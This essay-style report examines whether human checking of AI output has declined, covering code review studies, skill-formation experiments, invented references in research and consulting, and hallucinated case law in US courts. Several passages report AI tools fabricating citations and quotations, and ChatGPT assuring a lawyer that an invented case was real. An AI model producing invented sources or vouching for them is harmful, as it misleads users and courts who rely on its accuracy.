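The best before-and-after evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. At the start, most of the developers did not yet use AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. In April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

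Output per developer roughly doubled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, and each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

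These percentages hide the fact that people did more reviewing in total, because the number of changes more than tripled. If the starting percentages held in early 2025, then for every 100 changes at that time the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Changes a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes on which a reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
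| Changes no other person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes without any human review grew about ninefold.

Misplaced trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change, and found that people were about as likely to review an AI-written change as any other. After June 2025, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. So reviewers appear to have run short of time, which fits the economic argument for expecting less checking better than the psychological ones.

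Less checking suggests erosion only if more errors also get through, and He and colleagues found no sign of that. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes after their AI-written changes. These crude measures miss outages, security holes and code that will be hard to modify in two years, and He and colleagues say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They cite other studies in which AI-written code was more complex or needed more rework, and one controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble maintaining it.

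The company was also unusually eager to adopt AI and set no limits on spending for AI tools, so the same shift may be smaller elsewhere. Late in the study, it began to let AI approve some changes without a human reviewer. This policy was deliberate, and it was reasonable if the company knew which changes were safe, but that is hard to tell from the number of reversals.

### Inside the AI companies

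According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how often people check the code. A person can steer an agent by telling it to try again when a test fails, without reading the code, and the remaining 12% of changes may also have had a reviewer who changed nothing.

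Anthropic's figures have the same ambiguity. In August 2026 the company reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One researcher's remark can't establish how common this is, but it describes a change over time, and he is well placed to notice it.

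### Conflicting trends in open source

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so researchers can study many projects at once. The results of these studies differ even on whether checking has declined or increased.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general drift towards leniency doesn't explain the result.

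Yu and colleagues think habit best explains why reviewers commented less on the agents' code. They argue that reviewers who had learned from experience that the code was good would have approved more of it but inspected it just as closely. This isn't convincing, because someone with good evidence that a tool has improved has a reason to inspect its work less. Comments also tend to point out problems, so better code would attract fewer of them even from an equally careful reader. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

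Agarwal and colleagues instead found that review of AI-written changes increased. In their sample of public projects, over half of the AI-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. People seem to have merged the agents' work unread while the tools were new and later returned to their usual rules.

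Even this result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both views are defensible, because the developer didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but did write the instructions and may not notice mistakes in them.

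*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 84% had either no recorded review or only reviews by AI agents. But project maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the records understate human checking by an unknown amount. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The paper's own study of one company found no such difference after adjusting for the size of each change. AI-written changes at that company were larger, so size might also explain some of the extra rounds in the cited analysis.

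Some projects have responded with rules that generally permit AI help but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports research linking these rules to more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. Projects that adopt rules may have been more careful to begin with, but the association at least suggests that communities can defend a standard when they notice pressure on it.

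Most of these studies compare AI-written with human-written code from the same period. That can show whether reviewers treat the two differently, but it would miss a decline that affected both, for instance if the volume of AI code left reviewers less time for all code. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects going back to early 2024. They found that output grew while human review comments per line of code fell, and that the rate was far lower for accounts that submit work from fleets of agents. Comments per line is an imperfect measure because it falls whenever programs get longer, even if reviewers read just as carefully. Still, it's hard to see how reviewers could give many times more code the same attention per line.

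### What running the code can catch

Software is easier to check than most other written work because people can run it. If an AI tool invents a software package, a program that depends on it will normally fail as soon as someone tries to install the package, whereas an invented reference in a research paper causes no such failure. Some checking in software is immediate and takes almost no effort, so a programmer who runs the code before reading it closely isn't necessarily being careless.

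A successful run covers only the cases somebody tried. A program that divides a bill among customers may pass every test and then fail for the first customer with no purchases. Security flaws are even harder to catch by testing, because the program does everything its users want while also doing something an attacker can exploit. It therefore matters who wrote the tests, and 75% of respondents to Sonar's survey said their teams use AI to generate them.

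Human review also missed a great deal before AI. In November 2024 Google's security team reported that new automated tests written by AI had found 26 vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library on which much of the internet depends, and had probably been there for two decades. Since AI tools can find errors that human reviewers missed for years, a company could reduce human review and still have better-checked code. But it would lose the other benefit of review, which is that more than one person knows how the code works.

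### Do programmers still learn to find errors?

A reviewer has to know enough to recognize a mistake, and programmers have traditionally learned this by making their own. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial interest in finding harm.

The 52 participants were mostly junior programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to work as fast as they could.

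The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. Reports of scores "17% lower" refer to this gap of 17 percentage points. Relative to the other group's average, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. It finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to solve them alone. The gap was narrowest on questions about reading code, the skill closest to reviewing it.

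Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or verify their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
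| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the bottom three rows scored about as well as those who had worked without AI, or better. But the 86% is an average of two people, and all of them chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to start with. The randomized comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning on average in this setting, but not that asking better questions would have prevented the loss. The people who repeatedly asked the AI to check their code had the worst scores, so people can spend a lot of time on verification and learn very little if the AI does the verifying.

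Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) notes that the sample was small and that a quiz a few minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. The study also used a chatbot based on an older model, GPT-4o. Anthropic expects agents that do the whole job to have a larger effect on learning. That seems likely, but people who use agents may also have less need to know the details of a library like Trio.

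Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but made people worse when they later worked alone, particularly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. How people used AI mattered in all of these studies, and workplaces that reward speed will probably encourage the uses that teach people least.

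The control groups in these experiments provide a baseline, so the experiments are better evidence of an effect than the surveys. But the effect is on knowledge, and none of the experiments tested whether programmers who learned less also let more errors through on the job.

### References that nobody looked up

In research, the clearest sign of missing checks is the fabricated citation, a reference that an AI system invented and an author presented as real. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The NeurIPS papers had all passed review by several experts. A month earlier, GPTZero had reported more than 50 invented references in 300 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference.

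About 1% of the NeurIPS papers contained false references, and the organizers replied, correctly, that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. If a typical paper has 40 references, about one reference in 1,900 across the conference was false, so a reviewer who looked up every reference in every paper would have found very little for the effort. In the affected papers, however, about one reference in 20 was false. The authors were much better placed than the reviewers to know that they had used AI to find sources, so checking the references was plainly worth a few minutes of their time.

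The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease, "bixonomania", to see whether AI systems would repeat it, according to SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in southeastern Europe. In her fake paper, she said in the first paragraph that the disease didn't exist, thanked Professor Sideshow Bob for funding and placed some of the research aboard the USS Enterprise. Chatbots nevertheless began to describe bixonomania as a real condition, and researchers then cited it in a medical paper.

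Reading one paragraph of this reference would have exposed the problem, but looking it up would not have, because the document existed. Osmanović Thunström suspects that the researchers asked an AI system for rare conditions, saw a credible-looking reference and didn't open it. SEE Check points out that if nobody had noticed, further papers could have cited the first one, making the disease appear to have several independent sources. Each researcher could have confirmed that the previous paper existed and still have been wrong.

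Researchers also cited carelessly before they had AI. In 2003 the physicists Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined thousands of citations to a well-known paper. They found misprints in 196 of them but only 45 different misprints, which suggests that most of the people who made them had copied the reference from someone else's list. They estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it. Some researchers also cited a paper that didn't exist. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing traced "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 publications had cited, to a made-up example in a publisher's formatting instructions.

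This history makes it hard to say that standards of citation have fallen. There is no count from before chatbots to compare with GPTZero's, and older evidence suggests that many authors never opened what they cited. But that habit has clearly become riskier. A reference copied from another scientist's bibliography usually led to a real paper on roughly the right subject, whereas one copied from a chatbot may cite a paper that doesn't exist. Authors who check as little as they did in 2003 therefore fall further short of the checking that the risk justifies.

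Consulting relies on similar trust, but with a paying client. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm gave the federal employment department a report on the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for it. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He also found other references to research that didn't exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

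A single case can't show a trend, and consultants' reports contained bad references before AI. But several people at the firm and the department had reasons to check this report, and only an outside reader with specialist knowledge found the errors. One was an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, in a report about whether the government was applying the law correctly. The department's assurance about the recommendations is less reassuring than it sounds, because either the recommendations didn't depend on the sources, which then served no purpose, or they did and someone needed to rework them.

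## Has checking declined in legal work?

Courts require lawyers to look up the references they cite, while scientists and consultants have no rule on how many they must look up. Judges also often explain in writing how someone broke the rule, so legal work has a clearer standard of checking than research and a better record of failures. The rule matters because American and English judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions. If a lawyer cites a decision that doesn't exist and nobody notices, the judge may apply law that no court made.

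### The checks on a court filing

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In practice, the signer has to find each decision the filing cites and read enough of it to know that it supports the point. The rule covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that New York's state courts have a similar rule, which also binds everyone who signs.

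The opponent's lawyers check next, and they have reason to be thorough because exposing a bad citation helps them win. Finally, the judge's law clerks read the main authorities before the judge rules. But many people in court have no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database, so their opponents' citations may go unread. Clerks have little time, with 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025 (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). Everyone involved can also save effort by assuming that someone else has checked.

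### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would help. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief in March 2023 without reading the cases in it.

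Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of those cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real, and ChatGPT had said yes, but this was not a check because the answer came from the same source as the case.

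In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. The signer's check failed twice, first when LoDuca signed the brief and again after the firm received a specific warning, but the opponent and the judge caught the error before it could affect the ruling.

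Castel attached a copy of the invented Varghese decision to his order as a warning. The two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded its full text into their databases, with links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both services removed the text within days, and that only one other court has cited Varghese since, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

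Mata became the famous example, but eDiscovery Today (2025) reports a decision from eight days earlier in which a person without a lawyer had cited several false cases. Invented citations also existed before chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009, but describes such fabrications as rare.

### The rising count and the recent fall

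Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinations, meaning false material that an AI system made up. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls.

Charlotin's database had 121 cases in its early weeks (beSpacific, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By late December 2025 it had 712, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It listed 1,352 in April 2026, 2,184 on 10 October according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor, and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

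The number of new decisions each quarter is more informative than a running total, which can only go up. Robert reports 462 new decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions reach the database late. Subtracting the 2026 decisions from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then. An October count in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives nearly the same result. If the third-quarter figure grew by the same proportion, it would reach almost 500 and the decline would disappear. The delay is probably shorter now that Charlotin has been collecting for longer, so part of the decline may be real.

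### What the count shows about checking

Most decisions in the database involve invented cases, and citing an invented case is good evidence that nobody looked it up. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin listed from two weeks in January 2026, 47 involved something invented outright, nearly always a case. The other three involved false quotations.

A lookup is less conclusive, though, for people without a subscription than it is for lawyers. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on real briefs and found 132 genuine citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a large free database of American decisions. Someone who finds nothing there can't be sure that the case is fake. CanLII, a free Canadian database, covers nearly all recent decisions in Canada, so a tribunal there could reasonably expect a person without a lawyer to do "a simple search on CanLII".

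The count still can't establish that lawyers check less than they used to, because there is no obvious total to compare it with. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. This ratio can make the problem look smaller than it is, because many lawsuits end without anyone filing a legal argument, and in many others nobody used AI. The useful figure would be the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain an invented citation, but measuring it would require checking a random sample of briefs.

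AI use has also grown. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in which software flagged about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026 as containing AI-generated text. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. These estimates are uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings. But if AI use has grown even roughly this fast, the number of false citations could have multiplied without anyone becoming less careful with AI.

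Courts may also have become better at noticing false citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that this explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair reply to the idea that Charlotin has become better at finding decisions, but it doesn't rule out that judges and opposing lawyers have become more alert. If nobody noticed a false citation in 2023, no judge wrote about it, so Charlotin has no decision to find now.

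For the same reason, the database misses every error the court didn't catch. UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. The missing errors are probably concentrated where later checks are weakest, such as cases with no opposing lawyer.

There is also no good baseline for how often lawyers checked citations before generative AI. Lawyers, like researchers, could always copy a citation without reading the source, so some of the lawyers in the database may check as little as they always did, and AI may only have exposed the habit.

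### Who gets caught

Most of the people caught in the United States had no lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analysed the American decisions in Charlotin's database up to early October 2025. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she counts 160 cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. UNC Law Library reported similar proportions in June 2026, about 60% and 40%.

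Many people who go to court without a lawyer couldn't have afforded one, and some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They never met the professional standard, so their errors do little to show that it has declined. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share brought by people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. If AI helped some of them bring claims they couldn't otherwise have made, the false citations are one downside of wider access to the courts.

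The 114 cases involving lawyers are better evidence about the profession. Pfefferkorn found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that small firms check less, because most American law firms are small. But lawyers in small firms often have no librarian or junior colleague to check citations, and Pfefferkorn describes the heavy caseloads and personal problems that compete for their time. The cases also involve large firms, including K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that courts were still receiving false material from prominent firms in April 2026.

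Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, six Westlaw's AI tools and three Lexis's, so the output of paid specialist products needs checking too.

### How often the tools are wrong

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, designed their AI research tools to search real legal documents before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools in 2024 and published their final results in 2025. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Stanford HAI noted that they made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The companies have since changed their products, so those rates describe earlier versions.

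In a newer test, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The earliest models, based on GPT-3.5, invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures leave out real cases that don't support the argument, so the full error rates would be higher.

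This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent decline, but the two may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues tested only free models and stopped in late 2025. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that the newest models almost never invented references in a Stanford study, though that study wasn't specifically about law.

Even a more accurate model can leave people with more to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited less familiar cases. A typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A lawyer may recognize a famous case from memory but has to look up an obscure one.

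As the models improve, fewer false citations will reach the courts even if lawyers don't check any better. So the decline in 2026, if it holds up, helps judges but isn't evidence that lawyers have started reading the cases again.

### When the next check fails too

Failures to check are most telling when someone had a specific reason to check. In January 2026 the defendants in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day the lawyer responsible, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

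Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Rollo had assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, but he filed the brief without rechecking it himself. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. His clients won the fee dispute, so their legal position was sound even though the brief supported it with false law.

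Other lawyers have made the same mistake after a warning. In Techdirt's posts on *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing false cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief containing more. Looking up a handful of cases takes little time, and the lawyers knew the court was watching, so time pressure can't fully explain the repeated mistake. They may have thought the problem was the wording, or asked the same kind of tool to fix it.

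Prosecutors have made these errors in criminal cases. A prosecutor in Nevada County, California, filed a brief that cited eight cases, three of which did not exist, and then blamed "scrivener's errors" (Jenner & Block, *California Courts Send Clear Message*). Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that an appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four of the county's cases.

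Judges have also issued false citations. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and other errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

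Many state judges ask the winning side to draft the order, which is a further weakness. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order containing false citations from one side's lawyer. An appeals court noticed and set the order aside. In Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, John Browning, a former appeals judge, expects more such cases where judges are busy and trust the lawyers' drafts. A California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*.

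Such errors do more damage than a false citation in a brief, because other courts may follow the ruling. They also show that the three checks are less independent than they look. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft relies on the lawyer, who may have relied on a chatbot, and if the other side doesn't object, possibly no one has read the cases.

### Have fines changed behaviour?

Two years of publicity about Mata clearly did not stop lawyers from making the same mistake. The programmer Simon Willison, who suspected after the first reports that the story would spread widely and protect lawyers, called that hope naive in 2025. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases involving lawyers had accumulated over more than two years. Eight months later, in June 2026, there were about 420, according to UNC Law Library's figures, though some of these were older decisions that Charlotin found later.

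Courts have raised the penalties, but large ones are unusual. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. In the January sample from Charlotin's database, 21 of the 50 decisions ended in a warning and only five in an order to pay a fine or the other side's costs. Many of the warnings went to people without lawyers, for whom a large fine would often be too harsh. Some judges are also lenient with lawyers. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a Los Angeles judge who set a fine one cent below the amount that requires a report to the State Bar.

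Oregon's state courts have set fines of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. ComplexDiscovery describes a federal case in which fines at these rates came to $15,500 for 15 citations and eight quotations. When fines are fixed, lawyers have less financial reason to check citations as the tools improve. Suppose that looking up a citation costs a lawyer $5 and always exposes a false one. If 6.57% of the citations are false, as with GPT-5.1, the $500 fine alone makes the lookup worthwhile as long as courts catch at least 15% of the false ones. If only 1.23% are false, as with the best GPT-4o version, courts would have to catch about 81%.

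Lawyers who are caught risk their reputation, clients and licence as well as a fine. But those risks can deter them only if they consider them before filing. Fines work better on lawyers who know they are taking a chance, because a lawyer who trusts the tool completely sees no chance of a penalty and won't be deterred by one of any size.

The fines may also have prevented even more false citations. Growing use of AI could hide an improvement in care. We can't tell from the count alone, because AI use, detection and penalties all increased over the same period.

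### Certification rules and citation checkers

In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". California's State Bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

Critics can fairly object that lawyers already make this promise when they sign a filing. Rollo had signed his brief, and another sentence above the signature might not have made him read the cases. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file a false citation anyway. If everyone adds the sentence automatically, it will become as routine as the signature.

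Still, a specific promise leaves less room for excuses than a general duty of reasonable inquiry. It may also help people without lawyers, who are less likely to know that signing a filing means vouching for its citations. Florida's rule is too recent for there to be good evidence of its effects. A fair test would compare false citations before and after May 2026 in Florida and in similar states that made no change, counting lawyers separately from people representing themselves.

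Citation checkers instead reduce the effort of checking. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, that compare citations with court records. Anyone who can use such a tool can now easily check whether a case exists, so failing to check is harder to excuse.

Checking whether a real case supports the argument remains difficult. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) introduced errors into genuine citations. When he replaced the cited decision with an unrelated one, 14 AI set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he kept the decision but changed the page number to one that did not support the claim, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions. The models tended to accept a page if it was on the right topic.

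These checkers could therefore remove the obvious errors but leave the kind that survived Rollo's correction. A lawyer who sees that every case exists may feel the work is done. The opponent and the judge's clerks will also find the remaining errors more slowly, since they have to read the decisions to notice them. Charlotin's count could then fall even if lawyers read no more than they do now. The cases still counted would be harder to interpret, because a lawyer who misdescribes a real decision may have read it and misunderstood it.

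## Is it enough that a result works, if nobody knows why?

Some of the errors described so far didn't change the outcome. Rollo's clients won their fee dispute although his brief misdescribed the law, and the Australian government kept Deloitte's recommendations after the false references were removed. If a result holds up, it isn't obvious what anyone loses by not knowing why. Few airline passengers could explain what keeps an aeroplane up, but aeronautical engineers can. Machine learning, which includes generative AI, often gives results that nobody can explain. The software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even the people who built it may not know how it reached a particular answer.

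### Intellectual debt

The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares using an answer before knowing why it works to borrowing, because people get the benefit at once and put off the work of explaining it. His main example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and scientists explained, by his dating, in 1995. The date depends on what counts as an explanation, since the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Even by the earlier date, patients had benefited from aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone could explain it.

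Zittrain doesn't object to using results that nobody can explain, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He worries about scale. Drug companies have long found medicines by trying substances on mice and then on people, without needing a theory of why they work. Machine learning extends this method to any field with enough data. Developers give the software many examples with known outcomes, and it adjusts itself until its answers match those outcomes. Unexplained results used to build up mainly in medicine, but they can now also build up in finance, insurance and weather forecasting.

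He describes three dangers. One is that people can't tell how an unexplained system will behave in unusual cases. Students at MIT changed a photo of a cat in ways that people couldn't see, and Google's image software then identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. That software is now old, but good average results can still hide a rare failure. Suppose a model is always wrong about one group, which makes up 1 in 200 patients, and right about 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 89.55%, so anyone looking only at that figure would hardly notice the failure.

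Another danger is that systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking about $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary book on fly genetics. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Both rules were simple, and the sellers presumably understood their own, but nobody had considered them together. Eisen could work out what had happened from a few days of prices, but probably couldn't have if both sellers had used machine learning. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, since ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, without counting larger groups.

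The last danger is that people lose the incentive to look for theories. Companies hold much of the useful data and may be satisfied with answers that work, and research funding may shift the same way. There are some signs of this. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI researchers themselves have felt less need for explanations because they could keep improving their models by adding data and computing power. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* observes that large AI companies' "AI scientist" products mostly search and summarize the literature and propose hypotheses, and do little to investigate mechanisms.

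Answers can now also arrive much faster than explanations. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, an AI system designed, ran and wrote up a psychology experiment with 288 participants in about 17 hours, not counting data collection. If many laboratories work at that speed, unexplained findings will pile up even if scientists keep explaining as many as before. But a useful answer can also prompt people to look for the theory behind it. Once researchers knew that aspirin worked, for example, they had good reason to study why.

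Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where people rely on answers they can't explain. Researchers could use it to identify the most dangerous cases and try to explain those first. Companies whose systems reach a certain level of public use would let academics examine the data and algorithms, somewhat as patent law requires inventors to publish their methods in return for protection. The record could ignore AI-generated pizza recipes and concentrate on areas such as health. Companies would probably resist opening their systems, but even a simple record would help if it showed who relies on a system, under what conditions it has been tested, and what would show that it had stopped working.

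### Medicine's case for tested results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that demanding explanations can do more harm than good. He accepts that structural engineers should be able to explain their decisions, because they know the relevant causes well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear. Doctors seldom understand causes that well. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to London, quotes him as writing that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. A doctor's sense of how an elderly patient with three illnesses will respond to a drug is also hard for anyone else to inspect.

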